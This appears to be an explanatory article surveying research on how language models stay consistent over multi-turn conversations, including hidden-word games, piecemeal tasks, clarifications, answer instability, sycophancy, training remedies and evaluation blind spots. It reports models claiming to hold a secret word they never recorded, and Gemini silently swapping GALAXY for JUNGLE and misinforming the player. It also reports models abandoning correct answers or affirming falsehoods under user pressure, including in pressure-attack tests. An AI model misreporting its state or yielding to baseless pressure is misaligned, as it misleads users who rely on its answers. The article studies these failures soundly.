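| Setup | Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B | Hangman, Qwen3 235B | Diagnosis, GPT-OSS 120B | Diagnosis, Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 12 | 12 | 26 | 14 |
| Mem0, a memory store | 6 | 8 | 50 | 18 |
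| All earlier reasoning kept | 82 | 98 | 54 | 82 |
| Private notes | 98 | 100 | 96 | 56 |

Models that had only the transcript failed in several ways. Some accepted both the revealed word and at least one other, which was the most common failure of GPT-OSS 120B in Hangman. Some denied the word they had revealed in another copy but accepted a different one. GPT-OSS 20B typically denied all five. Qwen3 32B often gave the secret away during the game when playing the patient.

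GPT-OSS 120B most often revealed "planet", Qwen3 235B "apple" and GPT-OSS 20B "python". In principle a model could pass by always choosing its most frequent word, but the low scores show that these models didn't do so reliably.

In one example, Mem0 had saved the player's guesses and the number of lives but no secret word. The word had never appeared in the conversation, so searching the transcript couldn't recover it.

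#### Private working memory

The private notes are a short text that the model receives on every turn and the user doesn't see. After each reply, the model is called again with the conversation, the reply and the reasoning behind it, and it rewrites the notes. In Hangman, the notes hold the secret word and details such as the guessed letters and remaining lives. They usually took up fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as keeping all of the model's reasoning took.

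The rise from 12 to 100 per cent for Qwen3 235B is strong evidence that the missing record caused its failures in Hangman. Giving GPT-4o its object helped much less in the yes-or-no game of Huang and colleagues, probably because a record of the object doesn't make judgements about it reliable. GPT-4o had to make up to 250 judgements about size, weight and hardness, whereas in Hangman the model only had to compare a candidate with the word in its notes.

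The software also has to save the secret every time. When Baldelli and colleagues made note-taking optional for Qwen3 32B, it passed 12 per cent of Hangman games, compared with 92 per cent when the software updated the notes after every reply. In the diagnosis game the same model passed only 18 per cent even with automatic updates.

This also matters outside games. A medical student who practises on a simulated patient may get answers that fit one illness at first and another later. If each answer is plausible, the student has no way to notice the change and may learn the wrong lesson.

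### Whether current products keep the reasoning

When playing Hangman, reasoning models often do choose a word in the text they write before replying, but that choice is lost if the text isn't carried into the next turn. On 25 November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues played the game with ChatGPT (GPT-5.1), Gemini (Gemini 3) and Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5). All three replied that they had a word and answered a guess of the letter A. When challenged, all three correctly replied that no word was written anywhere in the conversation.

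Gemini displayed a summary of its reasoning, which makes the failure visible. On the first turn it chose GALAXY and showed six blanks. On the next turn the summary showed JUNGLE as the secret word, and Gemini told the player that there was no A, although GALAXY has two. A player who saw only the replies would have found nothing wrong, because JUNGLE has six letters and no A.

Developers' options have since changed. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, said that the software discards reasoning tokens between steps. The current version says this is still the default for models released before GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 models receive the available reasoning from earlier turns unless the developer turns that off, and GPT-6.1 Sol also supports the feature. The feature works only if the application stores the earlier responses with OpenAI or sends them back in full,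 and only within one family of models. If a user starts a game with GPT-5.5 and switches to GPT-5.6, the reasoning that contains the secret word doesn't carry over.

According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 could already keep all its earlier reasoning through a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that an application has to send the reasoning back unchanged, and that some models can't read reasoning from others. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning, so if an application switches from Fable to Opus in the middle of a game, Opus answers without the word recorded there. When the application switches back, Fable can read its own reasoning again.

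These documents describe what developers can do, but a particular chat application may still leave the reasoning out. The model may also not have written any reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking* notes that Claude can skip this step when a request is simple. Thinking of a number and saying "ready" is a very simple request, so the model may claim to have chosen a number without having written one anywhere.

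## When the model clings to an early guess or gives up a correct answer

Unlike a secret number, an answer the model has written down stays in the transcript. The model can still keep an early guess after new information rules it out, or drop a correct answer because the user expresses doubt.

Suppose a user asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight. Over the next few messages, she adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. Then she mentions that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. Jay therefore gains only 12 an hour, so the right answer is five hours, but the model has to work this out from a transcript that already includes its earlier answer of three hours.

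### Tasks revealed one message at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took the snowball problem from an existing maths test and split it up in this way. They did the same with about 600 tasks of six kinds: school maths, Python functions, database queries, commands for other software, captions for tables, and summaries of documents. The first message states the general aim, and each later message adds at most one detail. For most tasks, another model played the user and chose which detail to reveal next, so that it could respond to questions.

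Fifteen models attempted three versions of each task: the original in one message, its details as a list in one message, and the details one at a time. Scores on the list averaged 95.1 per cent of those on the original, so splitting and rewording the task did little harm. When the details came one at a time, every model did worse on every kind of task.

Laban and colleagues summarise this as a fall from about 90 per cent to 65 per cent, but their detailed results show a larger drop. On the four kinds of task with a right or wrong answer, the average fell from about 84 to 49 per cent. Across all six kinds, models lost an average of 39 per cent of their original score. Laban and colleagues call this getting "lost in conversation".

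To separate ability from unreliability, they ran each task ten times with each model and compared the best runs with the worst:

$$A = P_{90}(S), \qquad U = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

Here $S$ is the set of ten scores. Only the top tenth of runs score above $P_{90}$, and only the bottom tenth score below $P_{10}$. When the details came one at a time, ability, $A$, dropped by 16 per cent on average, and unreliability, $U$, more than doubled to about 50 points.

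This loss is larger than it may seem. Models could still solve most of the tasks in some runs but failed the same tasks in others. If a task has a right or wrong answer and a model gets it right in six runs out of ten, the model scores 100 for ability and 100 for unreliability. Even with sampling at its least random setting, a gap of about 30 points remained, probably because one different token early on can change the rest of the conversation.

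Splitting a task across several turns does no harm if each part stands alone. When GPT-4o received a German document two sentences at a time, its translation scored no worse than when it received the whole document at once. Each new pair of sentences leaves the earlier translation valid, unlike the detail about melting snowballs, which changes the entire answer.

The simulated users were more cooperative than many real ones and always supplied everything the task needed. The scoring was also generous. Laban and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference version of the paper that a model could try again after each message and got credit for its best attempt. The conversation ended as soon as an answer was right, so this test could not detect a model that finds the right answer and later abandons it.

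### How earlier attempts affect later ones

The low scores could mean that models overlook details scattered over several messages. Laban and colleagues tested this by having the user repeat the details. In one version, each message repeated all the earlier details before adding a new one. In another, if the conversation had failed, the user sent a final message telling the model that its solutions were wrong and listing every detail again. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved for the four kinds of task that have a right or wrong answer.

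| How the model received the details | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original task in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One detail per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Each message repeats the earlier details | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Full list repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Repeating the full list at the end recovered about half of the loss. GPT-4o still did 14 points worse than when it received the same list in a fresh conversation, even though the user had told it that its earlier solutions were wrong. The latest message contained all the details, so the remaining loss must come from the conversation before it. This is the best evidence in the paper that earlier text makes a model perform worse, although it doesn't separate the effect of the model's wrong answers from the effect of the rest of that text.

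Two other findings suggest that earlier wrong answers mislead the model. On code and maths, models scored an average of 30.9 per cent when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 per cent when they waited until the last fifth. Early attempts went with lower scores even though they left more chances to get the answer right, but the two groups may have contained different problems. Correct programs were also longer in these conversations, averaging 850 characters compared with 668 for the single-message version, as one would expect if models add to an old program instead of starting again.

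Part of the loss probably also comes from the model overlooking messages. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, 20 per cent of the citations were to the last batch and only 8 per cent to the second or third.

Written reasoning did not help, as the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the others. Their replies were a third longer on average, and Laban and colleagues suggest that longer replies contain more assumptions, which a model may later confuse with the user's requirements. Warning the models in the system prompt that the user would probably reveal the task bit by bit raised scores by about 1 per cent. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

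### Corrections that leave traces of the old guess

A wrong final answer could come from the old guess or from a new mistake. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, looked for traces of the old guess. In their example, a user asks for help with a memo for tomorrow's "review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes in an upbeat executive style. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a product rollout failed. The assistant adds the causes, but the memo still describes the failure as a learning moment.

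Lin and colleagues use Bayes' rule to define what the assistant should do with such a clarification:

$$p(z \mid D, c) \propto p(c \mid z, D)\, p(z \mid D)$$

Here $z$ is one reading of the request, $D$ is the conversation so far and $c$ is the clarification. Suppose the assistant gives the board meeting a probability of 0.7 and the engineers 0.3, and the user would send this clarification with a probability of 0.9 if she meant the engineers and 0.01 if she meant the board. Multiplying gives 0.27 for the engineers and 0.007 for the board. Dividing each by their sum lowers the probability of the board meeting to about 0.025. But if the assistant had been certain about the board meeting, the probability of the engineers would have started at zero, and no clarification could have raised it.

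Lin and colleagues call such premature certainty "early posterior collapse". They infer it from the model's output and do not measure any probability inside the model, so the formula describes how an assistant should behave.

Lin and colleagues tested Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash on short dialogues about writing, planning and coding. Both models did worse when the clarification came after the ambiguous request than when it came before. Gemini-2.5-Pro's success rate fell from 50.0 to 42.8 per cent, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 55.4 to 45.7 per cent. The researchers caution that this could partly reflect recency bias (a tendency to give recent text too much weight) or other effects of position. Recency bias alone seems unlikely to explain the drop, because it should have helped the models when the clarification came last.

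The main measure was contamination, a score for how much of the old reading survives in the final reply. When the ambiguous request came first, the results were:

| Task | Success | Average contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the high score for coding to the structure of programs. A wrong assumption about a function's input may affect every part of the code, whereas a writer can fix the tone of a memo sentence by sentence. In coding tasks, models acknowledged the correction 93.5 per cent of the time and acted on it 86.4 per cent.

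However, contamination probably explains only a minority of the failures. Models working from the full conversation succeeded on 43.2 per cent of tasks, yet only 1.2 per cent of replies had a contamination score of 2 or more.

Summaries, such as those made during compaction, can make the problem worse. Of the summaries that Lin and colleagues examined, 62.5 per cent presented an open question as settled, and 5 per cent recorded the wrong reading. Working from a summary raised success to 48.7 per cent but also raised average contamination from 0.177 to 0.228.

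Lin and colleagues also told models to discard their earlier assumptions after the clarification and rebuild the answer from scratch. The success rate rose from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. The success rates are consistent with 7 and 11 successes in 40 attempts, and chance could easily produce that difference. They describe the test as a small check on the mechanism.

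In another small test, the model resolved the ambiguity before writing anything, then wrote from the clarified request. This also reduced contamination to zero, compared with 1.20 for direct answers. Every request in these tests was deliberately ambiguous, so the tests don't show whether such a model would ask needless questions about a clear request.

The study covers only two models from one company, and Gemini-2.5-Pro judged all the replies, including its own. Lin and colleagues say other researchers should repeat the study with other models and human judges.

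### Finding the wrong assumption

A user can get rid of an old guess by starting a new chat with all the requirements in one message, as Laban and colleagues recommend. They suggest asking the model to write that message from the old conversation, but its summary may include the old guess. The user can avoid this risk by listing the requirements herself.

*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) offers an alternative that keeps the valid parts of the conversation. Its system, Loci, works from a list of the conclusions the assistant has drawn. Suppose a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m." When the user rejects the proposed flight, the rejection shows that something is wrong but not which conclusion caused it.

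Loci considers every flight the user might want and works out which conclusions would have ruled it out. The score for conclusion $i$ is

$$c_i = \sum_x b(x)\,[1 - \ell_i(x)]$$

where $b(x)$ is the probability that the user wants flight $x$, and $\ell_i(x)$ is 1 if the conclusion allows that flight and 0 if it doesn't. For example, suppose the assistant has recorded "before 6 p.m." and "direct". After the rejection, Loci gives a probability of 0.6 to a direct evening flight, 0.3 to an evening flight with one stop, and 0.1 to a morning flight with one stop. "Before 6 p.m." then scores 0.9, and "direct" scores 0.4. The system deletes a conclusion with a very high score, asks the user about one with a middling score, and leaves the rest alone.

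In conversations where a language model misunderstood answers without being prompted to, Loci needed 46 to 79 per cent fewer extra turns than the best alternative to reach the right answer. The method needs a list of possible goals and a record of the assistant's conclusions, so it suits booking a flight much better than choosing the tone of a memo.

### When changing an answer is justified

Whether a model should change its answer depends on how much the user's message says about the truth. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

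$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid c)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid c)} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(c \mid \text{right})}{P(c \mid \text{wrong})}$$

Here $c$ is the user's message, and "right" means that the model's current answer is correct. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of such questions right, so the odds are 9 to 1. If users write "are you sure?" twice as often after a wrong answer as after a right one, the odds fall to 4.5 to 1, and the answer is still about 82 per cent likely to be correct. The message is a reason to check the answer, but not to change it unless the check turns up a mistake. Asking again in the same words adds little evidence, because it mostly repeats the same doubt.

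The message about melting snowballs, by contrast, makes "three hours" impossible, so the model should drop that answer however confident it was. A model is also right to change its answer if it finds an arithmetic error when it checks, even though the user supplied no new facts.

A model that clings to an early guess therefore gives too little weight to an informative message, while a model that gives up a correct answer gives too much weight to an uninformative one.

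### Doubt without new information

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) measured how models respond when the user expresses doubt without adding any information. After each multiple-choice maths question, the researchers sent the same short message nine times. The table shows accuracy on the first answer and at its lowest point afterwards.

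| Message | GPT-4.1-nano | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| "Think again" | 30.3% → 24.6% | 40.7% → 30.1% |
| "Are you sure?" | 31.6% → 26.8% | 41.4% → 36.4% |
| "You are wrong" | 31.5% → 19.1% | 41.0% → 29.1% |

Choosing the lowest point exaggerates the decline somewhat, because accuracy fluctuated from turn to turn. But when the researchers repeated the question to Gemini nine times without expressing doubt, its accuracy changed by only 0.2 to 2.8 per cent, so the doubt caused most of the decline.

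He and colleagues modelled these changes with two probabilities. Let $p$ be the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and $q$ the chance that a wrong answer becomes correct. If $a_i$ is the accuracy at turn $i$, then

$$a_{i+1} = (1-p)\,a_i + q\,(1-a_i)$$

and over many turns the accuracy approaches

$$\frac{q}{p+q}$$

With made-up values of 0.10 for $p$ and 0.15 for $q$, this level is 60 per cent. A model that starts at 80 per cent falls to 75 per cent after one challenge, while a model that starts at 10 per cent rises to 22.5 per cent.

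Challenging a model's answers can therefore raise a low score even if the model switches answers at random. GPT-4.1-nano began at about 10 per cent on the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, and gained about 2 points after repeated challenges. Random switching may explain this gain, according to He and colleagues. To find out whether a model really corrects itself, a tester has to count the changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong separately.

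#### Reasoning models

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models a harder test. Whenever a model answered a factual multiple-choice question correctly, they followed up with eight challenges in random order. In some they only expressed doubt, while in others they named a wrong answer, claimed expertise, said that most people disagreed, or insulted the model. The middle column of the table comes from the paper's counts of answers that changed from correct to wrong in at least one round.

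| Model | Correct answers changed at least once | Average accuracy under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6% | 98.9% |
| Grok-3 | 7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 96.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 14% | 97.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 16% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3 | 20% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 89.9% |
| Claude-4.5 | 52% | 86.3% |

GPT-4o, an older model without written reasoning, averaged 91.3 per cent in the same kind of test. Most of the reasoning models did better, but two did worse. Claude-4.5 did worst under challenge, although it had the highest accuracy before being challenged. Newer models have since replaced several of these.

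Many of the changes were temporary, but a user who stopped before the model corrected itself would have left with a false answer. Claude-4.5 changed 347 answers. In 173 of these cases it returned to the correct answer after two or more wrong rounds, and in 94 it switched back and forth at least three times.

Naming a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model. "Are you sure?" had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-120B but a moderate one on DeepSeek-R1. Claims of expertise were the least effective overall.

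Li and colleagues challenged only correct answers, so accuracy under challenge started at 100 per cent and could only fall. This undermines their suggestion that several models, which had higher accuracy under challenge than on their first answers, used the extra rounds to correct errors. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, so the test measures resistance to baseless doubt and does not show whether a model accepts a valid correction.

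The models' confidence scores were almost useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues measured their accuracy at this as 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They blame overconfidence produced by long reasoning. Feeding confidence scores into the models' replies, a defence that had worked for older models, failed here, and random scores worked better than the models' own.

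#### Repeated falsehoods and the pull of agreement

A model can also give up a correct answer when a user keeps repeating a false claim. *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (University of Arizona News, 2026) describes a test of seven models released between 2022 and 2025. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the repeated falsehood, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the least likely. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics. Some models contradicted themselves within one conversation, alternately accepting and rejecting the same claim.

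Four of the seven models, including GPT-4o, corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. A model that readily corrects itself may still accept a falsehood. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade, but mostly because the researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic answers.

A model may accept a false claim because it doesn't know the claim is false. An article in Stuff (2026) by one of the researchers behind another study describes a way to rule this out. A model first writes true and false statements about a film or book, then judges them in a separate conversation. The researchers then bring up one of the false statements as if it were true, for example by saying how much they love a scene that doesn't exist. Models sometimes accepted statements they had already judged false, so they could have rejected them.

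Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy, and training can strengthen it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compares ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. When users stated a wrong belief along with their question, the warm versions' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. It was also 6.8 points higher on plain questions, so the wrong belief accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points.

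### Training models to wait

If a model can solve a task stated in one message but not the same task spread over five, it already has the necessary ability, and training might teach it to use that ability in conversation. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) do this training in two stages.

The first stage trains the model on example conversations where the assistant waits or asks for missing details until it has all of them. The final answers in these examples are the model's own correct solutions to the same problems given in a single message. After this stage the model avoids early guesses, but it tends to keep waiting when it should answer.

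The second stage uses two copies of the same model. A teacher copy receives all the details in one message, and a student copy receives them one at a time and writes its own replies along the way. Training then adjusts the student so that its final answer becomes more like the teacher's, token by token. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{t \in Y} D_{\mathrm{JS}}\!\left(p_t^{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_t^{\text{student}}\right)$$

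where $Y$ is the set of token positions in the answer and each $p_t$ is a copy's probabilities for the next token. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, measures how far apart two distributions are by averaging the KL divergence of each from their midpoint. Both copies have the same information by the final turn, so the difference between them comes only from how they received it.

Chen and colleagues tested five models on maths problems split up by the method of Laban and colleagues:

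| Model | One message, before training | Several messages, before training | Several messages, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 78.7% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 77.1% |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4% | 61.2% | 82.4% |

After training, the models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their original single-message scores. The training also lowered the smallest model's score from 60.2 to 52.6 per cent when it received the same details in one message. The other four models' single-message scores changed by at most 4.4 points. Most of the models also used fewer tokens per conversation because they wrote short questions instead of long premature answers.

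For Llama 3.1 8B, the first stage alone raised accuracy from 44.7 to 55.6 per cent. Adding the second stage with ready-made replies from the assistant raised it to 60.0 per cent, and letting the student write its own replies raised it to 71.7 per cent. The full gain therefore depends on the model learning both to wait and to answer correctly after the kind of conversation it produces. With a little extra training on answer format, the improvement carried over to database queries and software commands.

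Chen and colleagues also discuss reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) takes this approach, using the model's single-turn performance as an anchor while training it on longer conversations. Contextual inertia is the tendency to continue an earlier line of reasoning after new information should have changed it. One drawback of such methods, according to Chen and colleagues, is that they take a lot of computation, because the model has to produce whole conversations during training. Another is that a single reward at the end doesn't show which turn went wrong.

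*Found in Conversation* tested models with at most 14 billion parameters on about 100 problems per task. The simulated user was cooperative and never disputed a correct answer. In one preliminary test, the user stated false values and corrected them later, and the trained Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as with a fully cooperative user. This suggests that the trained model can handle valid corrections, but a model that learns to revise more readily might also become easier to talk out of a correct answer. A fair test would have to mix real corrections with baseless objections and score the model on both.

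## Why ordinary conversation hides the failures and unusual prompts reveal them

A model can agree with its earlier reply without using it. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it likes music, and it says yes. Later, when that reply is no longer in its input, she asks again. The chatbot will probably say yes again, because people nearly always say yes to that question, and the user will think it consistent.

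We can calculate how often such agreement happens. If the model gives answer $i$ with probability $p_i$ each time, and its later answer doesn't depend on its earlier one, the two agree with probability

$$\sum_i p_i^2$$

If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, two independent answers will match with probability $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$, so a tester who asks the music question twice will miss the fault about four times out of five. If ten answers are equally likely, the probability of a match is only $10 \times 0.1^2 = 0.10$, and asking twice would expose the fault nine times out of ten.

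Real models use their earlier replies at least some of the time. If a model does so in a share $u$ of cases and otherwise draws a fresh answer, the probability of agreement is

$$u + (1-u)\sum_i p_i^2$$

A model that uses only half of its earlier replies would agree with itself 91 per cent of the time on questions about music, but only 55 per cent of the time on questions with ten equally likely answers.

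Unusual questions help a tester because they have no default answer. If she asks which of ten invented words would make the best name for a boat, the model has to use the transcript to repeat its choice later. She also has to check that the answers vary between fresh conversations, because a question with many possible answers can still have a default one. Many models, for example, favour 7 when they pick a number from 1 to 10.

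A familiar question can also expose the fault if the transcript contains an unusual answer. If the bot happened to say that it dislikes music, a newly sampled answer will match that reply only 10 per cent of the time. Unusual facts about the user can expose the fault too. Advice for car owners suits most people who ask how to get soil home from a garden centre, so a model that overlooks what users said about their cars will usually still give good advice, but not to a user who said she had just sold hers.

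### Why imitation does not rule out contradictions

Roller and colleagues expected contradictions to be rare in their bots' replies because they are rare in ordinary language. But training a model to imitate consistent text does not directly penalise it for contradicting itself. The usual loss for each token is

$$-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_t$ is the token that a person actually wrote, $x$ is the conversation so far, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before that token. Suppose a speaker has said that he is an only child, and his next message begins "My parents". If the model gives "parents" a probability of 0.5 after "My", the loss is 0.69. It is 0.69 whether the model puts the remaining probability on "dog", which would be harmless, or on "brother", which would contradict him.

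With enough examples, a model could learn that an only child doesn't mention having brothers. But it can also predict conversation fairly well by learning something much simpler, that people keep using the same words. This does little to rule out contradictions, because a contradiction often repeats nearly every word of the statement it denies.

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) measured how much probability a dialogue model gave to contradictory replies. The test used pairs of sentences labelled by whether the second followed from the first, was merely compatible with it, or contradicted it. After ordinary training, the model tended to give contradictory replies more probability than compatible ones. Contradictory replies had a perplexity of 12.5, or an average probability of about 8 per cent per token, while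 compatible replies had a perplexity of 36.7, or about 3 per cent.

To correct this, the researchers trained the model on known contradictions with an additional loss, called unlikelihood:

$$-\sum_t \log\bigl(1 - p(y_t^- \mid x, y_{<t}^-)\bigr)$$

Here $y_t^-$ is a token of the contradictory reply. A token with a probability of 0.01 adds 0.01 to this loss, while one with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of this one. The table shows how this training affected each kind of reply, and how often the model gave that reply a higher probability than a contradiction.

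| Reply | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Beat a contradiction before | Beat a contradiction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows from the earlier sentence, same dialogue | 8.5 | 9.1 | 72% | 96% |
| Follows from it, but matched from labels | 17.5 | 26.6 | 41% | 85% |
| Compatible with it | 36.7 | 39.4 | 18% | 78% |
| Contradicts it | 12.5 | 248.9 | | |

One speaker in the data said that he did not like running. Before the extra training, "I love running" had a lower perplexity (25.5) than "I despise running" (29.9). Afterwards, "I love running" rose to 226.9 and "I despise running" fell to 9.4. The model's perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9, so the training did little harm elsewhere.

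The gains were smaller when the model had a full conversation to work from. In that setting, compatible replies scored higher than contradictions 70 per cent of the time, up from 37 per cent. The experiment scored ready-made sentences, so it didn't measure how often the trained model would contradict itself in its own words. The loss also penalises only the kinds of contradiction that someone has collected and labelled.

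These results can hold even though the 2020 bots seldom contradicted themselves, because compatible replies vastly outnumber contradictory ones. A bot that can talk about anything will usually say something harmless, even if each contradiction is likelier than each harmless reply. A question about running leaves far fewer plausible replies, including the contradictory "I love running."

Three of the 2019 researchers also worked on the 2020 bots. The 2020 team also tried unlikelihood training, but only against phrases the bots overused. Training on feedback can penalise a contradiction if the person or model rating the reply detects it.

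### How the 2020 evaluation missed the failures

Roller and colleagues had crowdworkers open each conversation with "Hi!" and chat for at least 14 turns, with no instructions and no set topic. The conversations mostly stayed on the shallow topics strangers discuss when getting to know each other. One of the bots' training datasets consisted of 140,000 messages from crowdworkers doing the same thing, so the evaluation concentrated on the kind of talk for which the bots had the most default answers. The bots also changed the subject often, which cut off follow-up questions.

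Other people then read two whole conversations side by side and chose which speaker they would rather talk to for a long conversation, or which sounded more human. Nobody asked them to look for contradictions. On the first question, they chose the best bot 49 per cent of the time and humans 51 per cent. Roller and colleagues warned that this result made the bots look much better than they were.

The judges also missed the bot's overuse of stock questions, which was obvious from counting phrases. Unlikelihood training made the bot ask fewer of them, but the judges did not find it more engaging. Each judge saw only one conversation with each bot, where a stock question looks normal. Doubling the length of the conversations made no significant difference either, but those judges read only the second halves. Roller and colleagues suggested that judges might need to read the whole conversation,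 or that testers should get instructions, such as a topic to discuss in depth.

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, show how much general comparisons can miss. They collected 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, averaging 30 turns each. Annotators marked each response in which a bot contradicted itself. With 32 conversations per bot, these marks differed significantly in five of the six pairs of bots. When annotators instead compared whole conversations for consistency, the difference was significant in only one pair.

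### Contradiction rates with and without probing

The students in that study were cooperative, and could talk about whatever they liked. Self-contradictions, contradictions of the user and needless repetitions still appeared in about 5 per cent of the bots' responses. If a 30-turn conversation contains 15 responses from the bot, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of such a fault, the chance of at least one is

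$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

A fault that seems occasional when we count responses can therefore affect about half of all conversations.

In *Addressing Inquiries about History*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether bots contradict themselves when asked about their own statements. Their software picked out names, places and dates in a bot's message and wrote a question about one of them. If the bot said it would love to visit New York next year, the question might be "Where would you like to go next year?" Three annotators then judged whether the answer contradicted the original statement. The four bots tested included Blender, a 2.7-billion-parameter bot from 2020.

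Ordinary chats between these bots and students contained an average of 0.50 contradictions in about 15 turns. With the inserted questions, about 4.6 per conversation, the average was 1.69. The bots contradicted themselves in 36.8 per cent of their answers to those questions.

Factors other than the questions may have contributed to the increase from 0.50 to 1.69. In the probed conversations, each bot talked to another bot instead of a student. The annotators also had an easier job there, because they only had to compare each answer with one earlier statement. In the ordinary chats, they had to search the whole conversation and may have missed some contradictions.

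The rate of 36.8 per cent is more informative. The software asked about a statement right after the bot had made it, so the statement was almost certainly still in the input. The questions were ordinary, except that they asked for the same fact twice. People seldom do that in a friendly chat, which is partly why ordinary conversation hides contradictions.

Blender did worst of the four, contradicting itself in 44.1 per cent of its answers, although the 2020 judges had found it almost as engaging as a person. The settings may explain part of the difference, because the 2021 test drew tokens at random, whereas Roller and colleagues mostly used beam search, which would return the same default answer more reliably.

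#### What users report

Users often don't point out failures. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It marked 63 per cent as containing a failure. In 79 per cent of the failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

That figure overstates how rarely people react, because most of the conversations contained only one user message, and someone who leaves after one message can't complain in the chat. In conversations with several user messages, 50 per cent of failures passed without any sign from the user. Contradictions were one of the less common types of failure, and they tended to occur together with confident wrong answers.

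Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. Failure rates fell from 41.7 per cent to below 10 per cent. Most of the remaining failures again came without any sign from the user, but this was almost inevitable, since nobody replied to the new answers. The test also couldn't detect contradictions between turns.

### Whether rarity itself causes errors

Besides removing a default answer, an unusual prompt may make a model less accurate, because models can do worse when the correct answer is unlikely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression* because models learn by predicting the next token. They expected the effect even in tasks such as deciphering a message, where the likelihood of the text should not matter.

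*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when it was 29, a number people write less often. GPT-4 also decoded 51 per cent of messages in a simple cipher correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13 per cent when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

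Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how this could happen. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the list favours 29 over 30 by 3 to 1, but 30 is five times as common as 29 in the training text. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 5 to 3 in favour of 30. In the same way, a model may give a default answer instead of one based on a fact in the conversation if that fact only weakly influences the reply.

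#### Reasoning models

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated several of the tests with o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely messages to 92 per cent for the most likely.

o1-preview had much less trouble with unusual tasks than with unusual answers. It formed acronyms from the second letter of each word almost as accurately as from the first (99.9 against 100 per cent), though it used far more reasoning tokens. The rarity of a task did affect its accuracy when the researchers made the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", for example, it was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

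Current models have largely overcome the simplest of these problems. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models on five letter-counting items. Accuracy was 80.3 per cent without reasoning and 99.3 per cent with a high level of reasoning. Both Claude models were right every time, even without reasoning.

#### Familiar wording with an unusual answer

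Models still have trouble with prompts that look familiar but need a different answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they gave the well-known solution to the original puzzle.

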